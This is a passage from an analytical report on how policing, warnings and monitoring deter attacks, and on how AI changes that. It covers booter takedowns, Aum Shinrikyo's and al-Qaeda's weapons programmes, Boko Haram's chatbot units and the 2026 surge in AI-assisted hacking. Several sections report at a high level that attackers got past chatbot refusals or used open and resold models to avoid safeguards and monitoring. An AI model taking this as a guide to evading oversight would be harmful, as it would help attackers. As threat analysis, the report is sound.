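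Researchers disagree slightly about how long the December 2018 effect lasted. In *DDoS Hide & Seek*, Kopp, Santanna and colleagues (2019) examined five months of traffic from a major internet exchange and two internet providers and found only a temporary reduction. They also saw one of the seized services return quickly at a new address. Looking back, Vu and colleagues put the effect at a few weeks.

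The sentences had the least effect, much as Nagin's review would predict. A British court sentenced one teenager to 24 months, later cut to 21, for running a service that customers had reportedly used for 1.7 million attacks. Cases like this got plenty of press coverage but had no consistent effect on the number of attacks.

The closure of the HackForums market involved hardly any punishment. The immediate cause was a phone call between an FBI agent and the forum's owner. Booters had relied on that one forum to find customers, and when it banned them, they scattered to separate chat channels. A replacement forum opened a few months later but had attracted only about 800 members when it closed in 2018. Payment was another weak point. PayPal shut down booters' accounts in 2017, and their revenue dropped significantly before they moved to cryptocurrency. In slides about their study, Collier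 and colleagues add a third weak point, the people who keep the servers running. The work needs some skill but is tedious and earns little respect, so people who quit may be hard to replace.

### How quickly the market recovered

In December 2022 the FBI seized the sites of 48 booters, about half of those then operating. Twenty-three never came back. The other 25 returned, mostly at addresses that looked almost the same as the old ones, and half of them were back within 19 hours. In May 2023 police seized 11 booters, nine of them for the second time, and all 11 returned, typically within two days. The operators of the nine repeat targets had learned from the first seizure, and typically had a site running within an hour of registering a new address.

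The returning sites had 80% to 90% fewer visitors than the originals, but the number of attacks worldwide returned to normal within about six weeks. Customers probably went to the half of the market that police had left alone. Many already knew of other sites, since a quarter of visitors to the seized sites tried more than one of them.

Even if attacks had stayed 20% to 40% lower for the full six weeks, the operation would have prevented only 2% to 5% of a year's attacks. Police would need eight or nine such operations a year to sustain the reduction, and the result from May 2023 suggests that repeated operations have less effect. An analyst who assumes that the drop in the first month after a takedown will last all year will overestimate the effect on the yearly attempt rate by about a factor of nine.

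Attack counts may understate what the campaign achieved. Vu and colleagues also read thousands of messages on forums and in chat channels, where users had begun to think booters less safe and some operators had left the business. British police had encouraged this by setting up fake booters. Customers of the seized services who registered with a fake one as a replacement saw a warning that they were breaking the law. Police later revealed that the fakes existed, so that customers could no longer be sure who ran any booter they found. The aim was to make people distrust the market. That distrust may last longer than the loss of a web address, but there is no good measure yet of whether it did.

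### Warnings

The British adverts have the most encouraging result in the table for their price. From December 2017, the National Crime Agency paid Google to show a warning to people in Britain who searched for booters. The adverts cost a few thousand pounds, and attacks on Britain stayed flat for six months while attacks on other countries kept rising.

The adverts may have made arrest seem more likely without making it so, or teenagers may have learned from them that what they were about to do was a crime. The second explanation would make the adverts an example of removing excuses, one of the five families of situational crime prevention. It would also limit how widely the result applies. A warning can help someone who thinks an attack on a rival gamer is a prank, but a man using a cloned voice to rob pensioners already knows he is committing a crime.

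The effect vanished soon after the adverts stopped, so nobody seems to have learned a lasting lesson. One country's flat line could also have had other causes. Police elsewhere in Europe have since tried the same thing, with mixed short-term results according to Vu and colleagues. Still, a warning advert shown to people who search for a way to make sexual fakes of a classmate would reach much the same kind of person and cost very little to test.

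### What AI changes about getting caught

Booter customers were careless about hiding their identities. People who buy a skill they lack often don't know how to cover their tracks either. Only about 2% of visits to the seized sites came through public proxies, which hide a visitor's location, and none came through Tor, the best-known network for anonymous browsing. When someone leaked the customer database of the booter LizardStresser in 2015, British police arrested six people who had bought attacks and paid warning visits to about 50 others who had only registered. By December 2024, police had identified 300 users for further action in a single operation.

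A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can hold much more revealing records than a booter did. The requests are in the user's own words and may set out a plan weeks before anyone acts on it. These records could make people who plan alone, with no accomplices to inform on them, more likely to be caught than ever before.

Whether it would deter him is less certain. When investigators open an AI company's records after a crime, the company is acting as a detective, and Nagin found little evidence that detective work deters crime. To act as a sentinel, the company would have to notice the plan early, and the user would have to expect that. Dangerous users are hard to pick out because there are so few of them. Suppose that 100 of a service's 10 million users want to carry out an attack, and that a detector catches 90% of them but also flags one innocent user in 1,000. It would flag about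 10,000 innocent people along with the 90. A conversation or a warning, like the visits British police made, seems a more sensible first response to such a list than arrest.

Foreign jurisdictions weaken all of this. Booter operators had registered 88% of the addresses seized in the first wave with American companies, which the FBI could easily reach, but only 69% of those seized in the second. The number of addresses is small, but the drop suggests that operators were moving out of reach. A log is unlikely to get a fraudster punished if he pays with someone else's card from a country that ignores requests for help, although the company can still close his account.

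When someone runs a model on his own computer, no company has a log of its use. Police can still catch him at a later step, such as when he phones a victim or collects the money, so an analyst should lower the estimated chance of detection only for the planning stage. A fraudster has to deal with a bank and a victim, so most of his risk may come from the later steps anyway. If someone is planning a single attack, detection at those steps may come too late to prevent the attack.

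Publicity about monitoring will deter some people and push others towards local models. Suppose 100 people plan a fraud. Sixty use a hosted chatbot, where each has a 10% chance of getting caught, and 40 use a local model, where the chance is 2%. Police catch about seven. The chatbot's provider then announces what it can see. Fifteen of the 60 give up, 25 switch to a local model and 20 carry on. There are now 85 frauds instead of 100, but police catch only about three of the people behind them. Someone judging by arrests would think the announcement had backfired, even though it prevented 15 frauds.

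## Case histories of groups that sought weapons of mass destruction

Terrorists have seldom managed to use weapons of mass destruction, meaning biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. These are far harder to make than a booter service, which takes so little skill or equipment that operators could be back in business within hours of a police raid. Olvera, in *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, counts one fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s, the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001. No terrorist group has set off a nuclear weapon. Chemical attacks have been more common, but the best known, on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killed 13 people, fewer than some attacks with guns or trucks have killed.

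According to *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019), senior American politicians and political scientists once predicted a mass-casualty attack with weapons of mass destruction within five or ten years. Events have been less severe than many experts expected. Two groups, a Japanese cult and al-Qaeda, tried hard enough that their failures are informative.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo began in Tokyo in the mid-1980s as a yoga studio. Its founder, a partly blind acupuncturist who took the name Shoko Asahara, preached that the world was about to end. He first taught that his followers would prevent this, later that only they would survive it, and eventually he wanted them to bring it about. By 1995 the cult had about 10,000 members in Japan.

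Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, led a team that interviewed and wrote to former leaders of the Aum Shinrikyo cult, some of them on death row. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011) presents the results, which are the main source on the cult's biological programme. Japanese investigators had concentrated on the chemical weapons because those had killed people. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the project, summarises and assesses the findings in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*.

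The cult became violent gradually. In 1988 a follower drowned by accident during a ritual, and Asahara had the body burned in secret to avoid attention from the authorities. When the dead man's best friend tried to leave the next year, members killed him. They then killed a lawyer who represented members' families, along with his wife and baby son. About a dozen people in the inner circle carried out such crimes. Bleek thinks each crime made the next one easier, and made leaving harder because everyone was now implicated. Burnout and defection, which have ended many terrorist campaigns, were therefore unlikely to end this one.

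In 1990 the cult ran in Japan's parliamentary elections and won hardly any votes. Asahara then ordered work on biological weapons. Members released an agent in and around Tokyo that year, and tried again with a different one in 1993. The attacks apparently hurt nobody, and the authorities did not notice the ones in 1990.

Bleek thinks the cult most likely failed because it never obtained a dangerous strain. But it would probably have failed at several later steps too, so removing one obstacle might have made little difference. Suppose a plot has to get past five obstacles, with a 20% chance at each. Its chance of success is about one in 3,000. Removing one obstacle raises this to one in 625, and removing four raises it to one in five. An AI system that helps a great deal with one step may therefore be less dangerous than one that helps moderately with all of them.

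The police held the cult back once, by accident. In autumn 1990 they arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase, unaware that the cult was building a chemical weapons plant on the land. The leaders expected a raid and dismantled their weapons facilities, and the cult did not resume its biological work until 1992. In 1993 the police missed a better chance, when neighbours complained of a foul smell from one of the cult's buildings. Officers took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack.

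After failing with biological weapons, Asahara turned to chemical weapons, which the cult had been pursuing at the same time. Its attack on the subway with sarin, a nerve agent, killed 13 people and injured more than 6,000. Fox News' *Study* reports that Danzig's team considered persistence the key to this success and thought that even seemingly marginal groups could succeed with persistence and luck.

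### Why secret programmes learn slowly

Aum Shinrikyo had money, motivation and some scientifically trained members, yet its biological programme failed completely. Rosenau (2001) drew attention to this puzzle in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*. In *Barriers to bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) seeks an explanation in how people acquire and share knowledge, and argues that secrecy makes both harder.

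Much laboratory skill is tacit, meaning that people who have it often cannot put it into words and others learn it by working beside them. In Hear This Idea's podcast interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley gives an example from physics. During the Cold War, Western scientists did not believe Soviet measurements of the quality of sapphire. After the Soviet Union broke up, one of its scientists visited a British laboratory and showed his hosts the trick of greasing the thread that held the sapphire with oil from human skin. Even then, the British took about a year to match the Soviet results.

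Weapons scientists had the same difficulty, and their material was much less predictable. She and a colleague interviewed veterans of the American and Soviet biological programmes. The Americans could recruit from the best universities, but they told her they had needed about two decades to feel they knew enough.

A secret programme has to keep its people apart, so a scientist who has solved a problem may never meet the colleague who needs the answer. Its leaders also tend to choose staff for loyalty. In South Africa's secret programme, a dentist ran one of the facilities because he was loyal to the director. Aum lost practical knowledge when it moved its work from Tokyo to Mount Fuji for security, according to *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), a set of reviews of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's later book. Fear probably did further damage, because members who could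 be killed for leaving were unlikely to tell the leader that his project was hopeless.

Jacques Hymans, one of the reviewers, asks how the Soviet programme achieved anything if it had so many of these faults. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet plant at Sverdlovsk, and Hymans argues that it might have killed tens of thousands of people if the wind had blown towards the town. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that this was an accident with an agent still under development, and that an agent alone is not a weapon. Her distinction is reasonable, but an estimate of deaths depends little on whether an army would have accepted the agent as a weapon.

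Bleek gives Aum's incompetence about as much weight as the difficulty of the task. Members were easily distracted, and some travelled to Serbia to search Nikola Tesla's papers for designs for an earthquake machine. Aum's history is consistent with either secrecy or the whims of its leader, Asahara, causing the bungling. If secrecy was the cause, the next secret group will probably bungle too, but if it was Asahara's whims, a more patient leader might do better.

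### Al-Qaeda

*Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism* (Harmouch, 2025) describes a more disciplined effort. Osama bin Laden called acquiring such weapons a religious duty. In the 1990s, al-Qaeda paid $1.5 million for uranium in Sudan, though a bomb requires much more than uranium. It also contacted Pakistani nuclear scientists and set up laboratories in Afghanistan, where a Pakistani microbiologist and a Malaysian former army captain worked on anthrax. They had not produced a usable weapon when the American invasion ended the work in 2001.

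Harmouch argues that al-Qaeda had both the ambition and the technical ability, and that the United States and its allies stopped it by dismantling laboratories, disrupting plots and eliminating specialists. She relies heavily on intelligence officials. Michael Morell made the point most plainly when he credited American intelligence agencies, above all, with preventing any al-Qaeda attack on the United States after September 11. As a former acting director of the CIA, he was well placed to know, but he was also praising his own agency.

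Other groups had more freedom and still did badly. The Japanese police left Aum almost alone until 1995. Islamic State had about 30,000 fighters and at one point taxed more people than live in New York City. It produced only crude chemical weapons, although it was also fighting a war. Pressure from security services is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Police pressure matters more when a weapons programme takes longer. Suppose the police have a 10% chance each year of discovering a secret programme. A group that needs ten years has a 35% chance of finishing undiscovered, and one that needs three years has a 73% chance. If AI shortened the work from ten years to three, it would roughly double the group's chance of finishing undiscovered, even if the police were as good as before.

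Harmouch quotes a former CIA officer who called al-Qaeda's programme "highly compartmentalized" and professional, and takes this as a sign of how serious it was. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley considers compartmentalization a handicap because it keeps scientists from learning from one another. Both may be right, since compartmentalization can help a group hide its work while also slowing its scientists' learning.

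Al-Qaeda's interest in biological weapons came partly from its enemies' warnings. As Eden and colleagues recount, bin Laden's deputy, Ayman al-Zawahiri, wrote that "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly worrying that they were easy to make. After his failures, Asahara decided that American warnings were a trick to make groups like his waste their time. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley wants officials to talk more about how difficult these weapons are to make. Alexander Montgomery, another reviewer, wonders whether it would be better to let would-be attackers waste their efforts. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley answers that a weapon may be unachievable in one setting and achievable in another, and that leaving a group in peace gives it the stability it needs.

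AI companies have a similar problem when they announce that a new model might help someone make a biological weapon. The warning may lead to better safeguards, but would-be attackers also learn from it where to look for help.

### Poor weapons for most purposes

For the Golden Gate Institute for AI, Olvera interviewed biosecurity professionals with decades of laboratory experience and set out nine factors that they say make biological attacks rare. Some of their reasons would apply even if the weapons were easy to make. A virus is hard to aim, as Amodei also notes, and an attacker can't control the timing of its spread or easily vaccinate his own side without revealing the plan. Guns, bombs and cyberattacks are cheaper, quicker and more predictable.

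In 2016 a man with no training from any terrorist group shot 49 people dead in an Orlando nightclub. By comparison, the anthrax letters killed five people, and the FBI concluded that a US government biological weapons researcher had sent them. A group that depends on popular support has another reason to avoid biological weapons, since they might infect its own supporters.

Olvera adds that AI also makes bombs and cyberattacks easier, so it does not yet change the choice between weapons very much. This argument is persuasive for groups seeking attention, recruits or concessions, which have good substitutes for weapons of mass destruction, but less so for someone who wants to kill on a vast scale. Asahara wanted to bring on the end of the world, and would hardly have minded that a disease is hard to aim. In the formula for rare attacks, doubts about a weapon's usefulness lower *a* for most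 groups, but may barely lower it for the few that would do the most damage.

### Two estimates of who could do it

Olvera also reports two experts' estimates of how many Americans have the resources to misuse viral genomes. Matt Sharkey of RAND started with about 100,000 university biologists and doctoral students and estimated that 6,000 to 10,000 had the knowledge and equipment. Including private companies could raise the total to between 9,000 and 30,000. Michael Montague, of the Archimedes Network and the Quantum Biology Institute, started with 400,000 to 700,000 people and narrowed that to 40 to 70.

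Montague assumed that one person in ten has a particular skill that is hard to learn, that one laboratory in ten has the right equipment, and that one person in 100 could work unsupervised for long enough without anyone noticing. The last assumption explains most of the gap. Without it, his estimate would be 4,000 to 7,000, close to Sharkey's figure for universities. The two experts disagreed about how hard the skill is and whether colleagues would notice someone using the laboratory at night.

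Multiplying the three shares assumes they are unrelated, which is probably wrong. Montague's estimate would rise to between 400 and 700 if everyone with the skill already worked in a laboratory with the equipment, or if AI taught the skill to everyone in his starting group. But AI could not stop a colleague from asking why someone was in the laboratory late at night, so supervision may remain an inhibiting condition for longer than ignorance.

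Neither estimate measures willingness. If one person in 100,000 wanted to carry out such an attack, there would be fewer than one willing and able person in the country, even by the highest estimate. But this again assumes that skill and malice are unrelated, and one person with both was enough to carry out the anthrax letter attacks.

### The case for worrying now

Someone can accept that past fears were exaggerated and helped bring about the Iraq War, and still believe the danger is now real. On this view, earlier groups failed because the barriers were high, and AI and synthetic biology are lowering them. In August 2026, Stanford University scientists announced that they had used AI to design and make 16 new viruses, none of which causes disease in humans. The scientists were experts with a good laboratory, so their success is weak evidence about what a terrorist could do, but it makes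 old assumptions about what is possible less reliable.

Harmouch agrees that technology has lowered the barriers, and adds that the pressure on al-Qaeda has eased. American troops have left Afghanistan, and in 2024 the United Nations reported up to eight new al-Qaeda training camps there. Avril Haines, then the US director of national intelligence, said in 2023 that the United States could no longer collect as much information in Afghanistan as before. Senior al-Qaeda figures have kept publishing calls to acquire weapons of mass destruction. Harmouch acknowledges that there is little direct evidence of active work on biological or chemical weapons.

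Her argument about pressure is the stronger of the two, because she identifies a particular condition that has weakened. In her argument about technology, she often infers what people can do from what they can buy. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley told Hear This Idea that Libya and Iraq both acquired centrifuges for enriching uranium, but the equipment later turned up still in its crates because nobody knew how to use it.

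Her confidence about AI may be out of date. George Mason University (2024) summarises her view that AI does not remove the knowledge barrier, because new tools require new expertise. But AI systems have improved greatly since then, and can now supply some of the expertise needed to use other tools. On the podcast she doubted that a machine could ever judge by sight whether cells were healthy, as an experienced scientist can. Controlled trials with laboratory novices are better evidence of how much AI helps than the history of Aum is.

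AI might also weaken the organizational barrier. A person working alone with a capable model has no accomplices who might inform on him, and he doesn't have to choose between loyal helpers and competent ones or keep helpers from talking to each other. He would still need hands-on skill, though Olvera says automated laboratories could reduce that need.

### Few cases, several explanations

This debate relies heavily on the case of Aum. Reader (*Globally Aum*, 2012) calls it the "public face" of chemical and biological terrorism for security services and policy makers. It is also the only terrorist group in Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book, and she acknowledges that its resources and stable surroundings made it more like a state than most terrorist groups.

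Two failed biological programmes are weak evidence that the next will fail. Even if each had a 50% chance of success, both would fail a quarter of the time. Any numerical estimate of the probability of an attack therefore depends mostly on judgement.

Other attempts may also have failed without anyone finding out. The world learned the details of Aum's biological attacks because the police arrested its leaders for a chemical one. If the cult had disbanded in 1994, the earlier attacks might have remained unknown. Attempts may therefore be more common than the record shows, and a smaller share of them may have succeeded. Groups that considered such weapons and decided against them are even harder to find. The former leaders who did talk were recalling events many years later, and may have had reasons to play down their own part.

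Expert opinion can fill some of these gaps, but experts' answers depend on how they are asked. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley asked a former Soviet weapons scientist whether terrorists could make an anthrax weapon, and he said it would be easy. After she had him go through the work stage by stage, he admitted that it was not so simple. American veterans reacted the same way. An analyst who asks for one overall probability may therefore get an estimate that is too high. Asking about each step separately can produce one that is too low if the experts forget that a group like Aum may keep trying through years of failure.

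## Observed use of AI by armed groups and cybercriminals

Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda did their weapons work long before chatbots were available. By 2025 armed groups had had access to chatbots for more than two years, but most researchers thought these groups were adopting AI slowly and using it mostly for propaganda. AI did not seem to have changed cybercrime much either. Both assessments changed in 2026, when a researcher published accounts from former members of one armed group of how they had used AI since 2023, and attacks on computer networks rose sharply in the autumn.

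### Why researchers expected slow adoption

CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, by Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian, argues that terrorists are conservative about technology because failure is so damaging. A new kind of bomb that doesn't go off wastes money and embarrasses the group, and testing it beforehand gives the security services more chances to detect it. Guns and several types of bomb accounted for over 80% of terrorist attacks in the last decade. They work well enough that most groups have little reason to risk trying anything else.

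Many attackers fail because they panic, lack experience or get the logistics wrong, and a chatbot can't supply the trust and practice that a complicated operation needs. CSIS expects AI to make less skilled attackers modestly more competent, and calls the likely change "cumulative rather than revolutionary". It still expects terrorists to use AI. They are often good at adopting other people's inventions, as the Islamic State was with social media. Indian investigators say that a man accused over a bombing in Delhi in November 2025 had consulted both YouTube and ChatGPT about explosive devices, so it is unclear how much the chatbot added to the videos.

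Broekaert and Clarke's *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits* follows the Islamic State's online supporters, who started making AI images around 2023. After the attack on a Moscow concert hall in March 2024, one supporter circulated a news bulletin read by an AI presenter. Other supporters objected to using tools trained on unbelievers' data, and later videos blurred the presenter's face, apparently to respect a religious ban on making images of living beings. In June 2025 the magazine of the group's Afghan branch called AI a personal duty for every Muslim, then withdrew the statement. The magazine's practical advice was not very alarming, and included asking a chatbot for halal business ideas such as modest fashion.

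Broekaert and Clarke conclude that AI had so far saved the Islamic State effort without changing how it operated. But they think few plots involving chatbots are known because little information is public. Authorities never publicly discuss many foiled plots, and they seldom release the full details of successful ones. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) cites work by Broekaert and Lucas Webber that found a significant rise during 2025 in known plots involving commercial AI tools.

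As late as December 2025, the Associated Press article *Making nightmares into reality* (Klepper, 2025) reported that militant groups were experimenting with AI "even if they aren't sure exactly what to do with it", but at least one group apparently did know what to do with it.

### What former Boko Haram members described

Boko Haram is a jihadist movement in north-east Nigeria with two rival factions, one aligned with the Islamic State. Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members and published the results in July 2026 as *God Has Helped Us, and So Will AI*, a title taken from one commander's remark. People with inside knowledge of such groups rarely talk to researchers, and Juelich credits the access to almost a decade of work on Boko Haram in MCAC's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026).

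Accounts of the study disagree about when the interviews took place. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) dates them to summer 2025 and early 2026. Small Wars Journal seems to have mistaken the period of the events the interviewees described, 2023 to about mid-2025, for the dates of the interviews. The difference matters because the study describes people using older models with older safeguards.

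The former members said that both factions had set up units to put questions to AI systems and pass the answers to commanders. ASIS International reports that these units had five to 20 people. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that foreign operatives visited the Islamic State faction's camps several times between 2023 and 2025 to teach selected commanders. One session drew 30 to 50 leaders and fighters. The operatives brought laptops and stayed in touch afterwards to help. Other jihadist contacts trained the rival faction.

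Most of the uses were practical. Boko Haram takes many of its weapons from the Nigerian army, and its commanders used to wait for an Islamic State contact to explain unfamiliar ones. In the podcast discussion *How Terrorist Groups are Using Artificial Intelligence* (Byman, Bacon and Juelich, 2026), Juelich says that commanders now ask a chatbot and get an answer at once. Members also used AI to seek advice on explosives, plan attacks and review failures. One former fighter told Juelich that the group had once sent 200 men on an attack and lost 60, and had learned from AI that 20 were sometimes enough. ADF Magazine reprints a quotation from another former fighter, who said, "It is like a human robot! We used it a lot."

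These findings are consistent with the idea that terrorists prefer cheap and proven methods. A chatbot costs little, anyone can buy access to it, and a commander who gets a useless answer loses only a few minutes. By CSIS's own reasoning, terrorists should be quick to adopt such a technology. Boko Haram used AI to make better use of the guns it already had, so it was a mistake to treat AI as an exotic weapon that a group would have to choose over guns. The interviews support the expectation that groups would use AI for conventional attacks, but they contradict the expectation that adoption would be slow, at least for Boko Haram.

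The interviews covered only 27 people, and repeated interviews with the same person are not independent. People who have left an armed movement may exaggerate its powers or tell a researcher what seems to interest her, and some may have been repeating camp rumours about units they never worked in. But former members of two factions that fight each other described much the same arrangements. They are also less likely to have invented details such as laptops, paid subscriptions and rules about rank than to have exaggerated what the AI could do. The broad claim that both factions organised their use of AI is therefore fairly credible. We can only guess how far this extends beyond Nigeria. Juelich thinks similar training has probably reached other Islamic State branches, because the organisation shares its technical skills among them.

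### Whether the AI killed anyone

Interviewees said that Boko Haram's bombs became more powerful and its attacks better coordinated. But the group was also getting foreign trainers, captured equipment and practice during the same years, and any of these could produce the same improvement. The study does not measure how much AI improved the group's abilities, and does not claim that AI made possible any attack that would otherwise not have happened.

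AI's contribution is hardest to judge in the case of drones. The Islamic State faction had long tried to arm them, using the internet and help from abroad, and interviewees said that AI finally supplied the specific answers it needed. Even if they are right, AI may explain only part of the success, since people tend to remember the last thing they tried before something worked. Without AI, the faction might have succeeded six months later or not at all.

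Death counts are unlikely to show whether AI is helping armed groups. In the same podcast, Tricia Bacon, who studies terrorist organisations at American University, puts the typical gain from AI at 5% or 10%, perhaps 20%, and only for some groups. Suppose a group kills 1,000 people in an average year, its yearly total typically varies by 200 in either direction, and AI makes it 10% deadlier. The extra 100 deaths are only half the normal variation. For the difference to reach two standard errors, a common test of whether a change is real, an analyst comparing yearly totals would need about 32 years of data from before the change and 32 from after it, and the war would have to stay otherwise the same throughout.

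Some of the benefit might not show up in deaths among the group's victims. Interviewees said AI had helped Boko Haram lose fewer of its own fighters. A group that loses fewer fighters can carry on for longer, but no database of attacks would record the reason.

### What still limited them

Interviewees stressed a shortage of skilled people most. They knew the models could do more, but their groups lacked members with the technical knowledge to take advantage of this. Wrong answers were another problem. Some people died while experimenting with explosives after following a chatbot's instructions, though Juelich could not tell whether the instructions were wrong or the people made a mistake. Members learned that they still had to "supplement with our brain", as one put it.

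Distrust also limited use. Both factions hold many of their foot soldiers by coercion and don't trust them, so only mid-ranking commanders and above could use the tools, as with phones and the internet. A fighter with a question had to pass it up the ranks and wait for an answer. No test of a model would reveal this kind of organizational condition. The group probably lost a good deal of useful work because of the restriction, although it also kept the tools away from anyone who might have used them to desert.

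Refusals and closed accounts were less of a barrier, and interviewees described them as obstacles that trained members could manage. The companies have responded that their safeguards have improved since then, which is likely. Juelich replies that people still get past the safeguards on the latest models, and in November 2026 the US Government Accountability Office reported that four leading chatbots had produced viable attack plans for its investigators.

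Bacon says that al-Shabaab, the Somali jihadist group, seems to be behind Boko Haram in its use of AI. American air strikes may be one reason. The United States has been bombing the group at an unprecedented rate, so it restricts phones and internet access to avoid revealing its position. It is also teaching its members to use drones, and few organisations absorb two new technologies at once. Its propaganda already worked well in four languages, so AI had less to improve. Bacon acknowledges that she doesn't know everything al-Shabaab is doing, and that military pressure might eventually push it towards AI.

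AI may also be weakening other limits. When the Islamic State was losing Mosul in 2017, the quality of its vehicle bombs fell, mainly because so many of its engineers had died. Broekaert and Clarke use this to show how much a group depends on the practical knowledge of a few people. A unit that can ask a model for help loses less when an expert dies. It also has fewer reasons to message a distant adviser, and such messages have long helped intelligence agencies find people. Analysts who assume that killing specialists or intercepting messages holds a group back should therefore expect somewhat less from both.

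Juelich also heard that some former members were open to mass-casualty weapons, and that the leadership had apparently discussed biological ones, which seemed out of reach. Acquiring such a weapon was not controversial, but the leaders disagreed about whether to release it. This is second-hand testimony about private conversations, but it suggests two inhibiting conditions, a belief that the group couldn't obtain such a weapon and some reluctance to use one. Better AI could remove that belief without changing the reluctance.

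### The cybercrime that nobody could see

The FBI's fraud figures for 2025 suggest that AI had little visible effect on cybercrime that year, although cybercriminals had seemed more likely than armed groups to adopt it early. They already work at computers, lose little when an attempt fails, and soon learn whether a method makes money.

Researchers looked for an explanation in the forums where criminals trade tools and advice. The security company Sophos examined four of these forums in *Cybercriminals can't agree on GPTs* (2023). On two of them, it found only about 100 posts about AI, compared with about 1,000 about cryptocurrency over the same period. Many of the criminals were sceptical, and some suspected that the chatbots on sale for criminal use were themselves scams. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) also considered newer tools, including coding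 assistants and agents, and found that AI had still not significantly disrupted the business of cybercrime.

Several explanations fitted these facts. Criminals may not have needed AI, because stolen passwords and rented software kits already made them enough money. The models may have been too weak for the difficult parts of an attack, or the capable ones may have refused to help. The bottleneck may have been another step, such as turning stolen data into cash. Criminals may have needed time to build working tools around the models. Or they may have been using AI without anyone noticing.

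Forums are a poor guide to the last possibility because people there are talking to strangers, some of whom are police, and a criminal with a profitable method has good reason to keep it private. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that someone had used its coding tool to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. To the victims this looked much like ordinary extortion, but Anthropic could see how much of the work the AI had done because it had records of the tool's use.

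Research on terrorism had the same blind spot. Juelich points out that analysts concentrated on propaganda partly because they could follow it online. Islamic State supporters argued on public servers about whether an AI newsreader was sinful, while commanders in Nigerian camps were asking chatbots about captured weapons. Anyone who judged jihadists' use of AI by its online traces would have missed what the commanders were doing.

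### The autumn of 2026

On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (CyberScoop, 2026) describes how attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to commercial models. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but the centre did not consider them novel, and ordinary good security would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen.

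According to *Double Trouble* (Nippon.com, 2026), Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October. That is about eight times the daily rate in the spring, when it received fewer than 200 reports a month. On 5 December, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October (*FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks*, Newsweek, 2026).

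These reports don't show what share of the attacks would have happened without AI. Many of the Japanese breaches are thought to involve AI, but that doesn't mean AI caused them, and one weakness in a widely used product can produce hundreds of reports at once. The figures also don't show how much money or data the attackers got. Still, three authorities in different countries noticed the change within about three months. The Japanese figures are especially useful because they count breaches whether or not anyone suspects AI, so investigators becoming quicker to blame AI would not explain the rise in the total.

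The autumn's attacks weakened some of the explanations for the earlier quiet. It is now hard to argue that criminals had no use for AI because their old methods were good enough. Nor does it seem likely that refusals by the leading companies' models would have kept holding them back, since many of the attackers used other models or other people's accounts. The explanation that criminals needed time, either to build tools or for cheap models to become good enough, now looks considerably more plausible. Unseen use probably explains some of the earlier quiet too, but it can't explain the jump in Japan.

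Two explanations remain largely untested. Cashing out may still be a bottleneck, since criminals who breach a system don't necessarily get paid. The rise also doesn't show that more people have become willing to commit crimes. The same criminals may just be attacking more often, which would fit the description "faster, cheaper and more persistent" quite well.

The formula for rare attacks does not account for that possibility, because its attempt rate, *a*, does not distinguish between someone who tries once a year and someone who tries hundreds of times, as a cybercriminal may. For this kind of crime, an analyst should multiply the number of attackers by the number of attempts per attacker, because AI can raise attempts per attacker tenfold without changing the number of attackers.

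Lower costs also remove an easily overlooked protection, which is that some firms aren't worth attacking. Suppose breaking into a small firm takes $500 worth of a criminal's time and has a 1% chance of producing a $20,000 ransom. The expected ransom is $200, so he leaves the firm alone. If AI cuts the cost to $50, he attacks, and so does everyone like him, even though the firm's security hasn't changed. This ignores the risk of arrest, which is small for many of these criminals.

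The British finding about ordinary security is encouraging, but the centre can judge only the attacks it has seen, and undetected ones may be cleverer. Good practice was also available before September, and the victims had not followed it. Still, ordinary security measures should work fairly well against repeated attempts. An attacker with an independent 1% chance of success on each attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, but if a firm has repaired the flaw the attacker relies on, repeating the attack does not help.

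### Did safeguards push people to open models?

The attackers' choice of tools looks like the displacement one would expect from the crime studies when a substitute is cheap and easy to get, but it doesn't prove displacement. The British statement, as CyberScoop reports it, doesn't say that the attackers first tried a hosted model and were refused. Some may have chosen open models from the start because they cost less.

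The evidence of motive is better for Islamic State supporters. Broekaert and Clarke read their messages about open models on the group's main chat server up to April 2026. One supporter said he had used an open model to write code and found it flawless. Another liked that a model on his own computer would not pass his questions to a company that "may report you to the feds". Monitoring therefore seems to influence which models such people choose, although a few messages can't show how many switched, or how many others gave up on AI altogether.

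Someone running an open model avoids the developer's refusals and records. A resold account is still subject to both, and the company can still close it, but it is registered in somebody else's name. Resale therefore removes much of the benefit of tying accounts to a payment card. In a threat model, an analyst should lower the estimated chance of identifying the user in both cases, but the estimated chance of blocking the request mainly for open models.

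### How to read an absence of incidents

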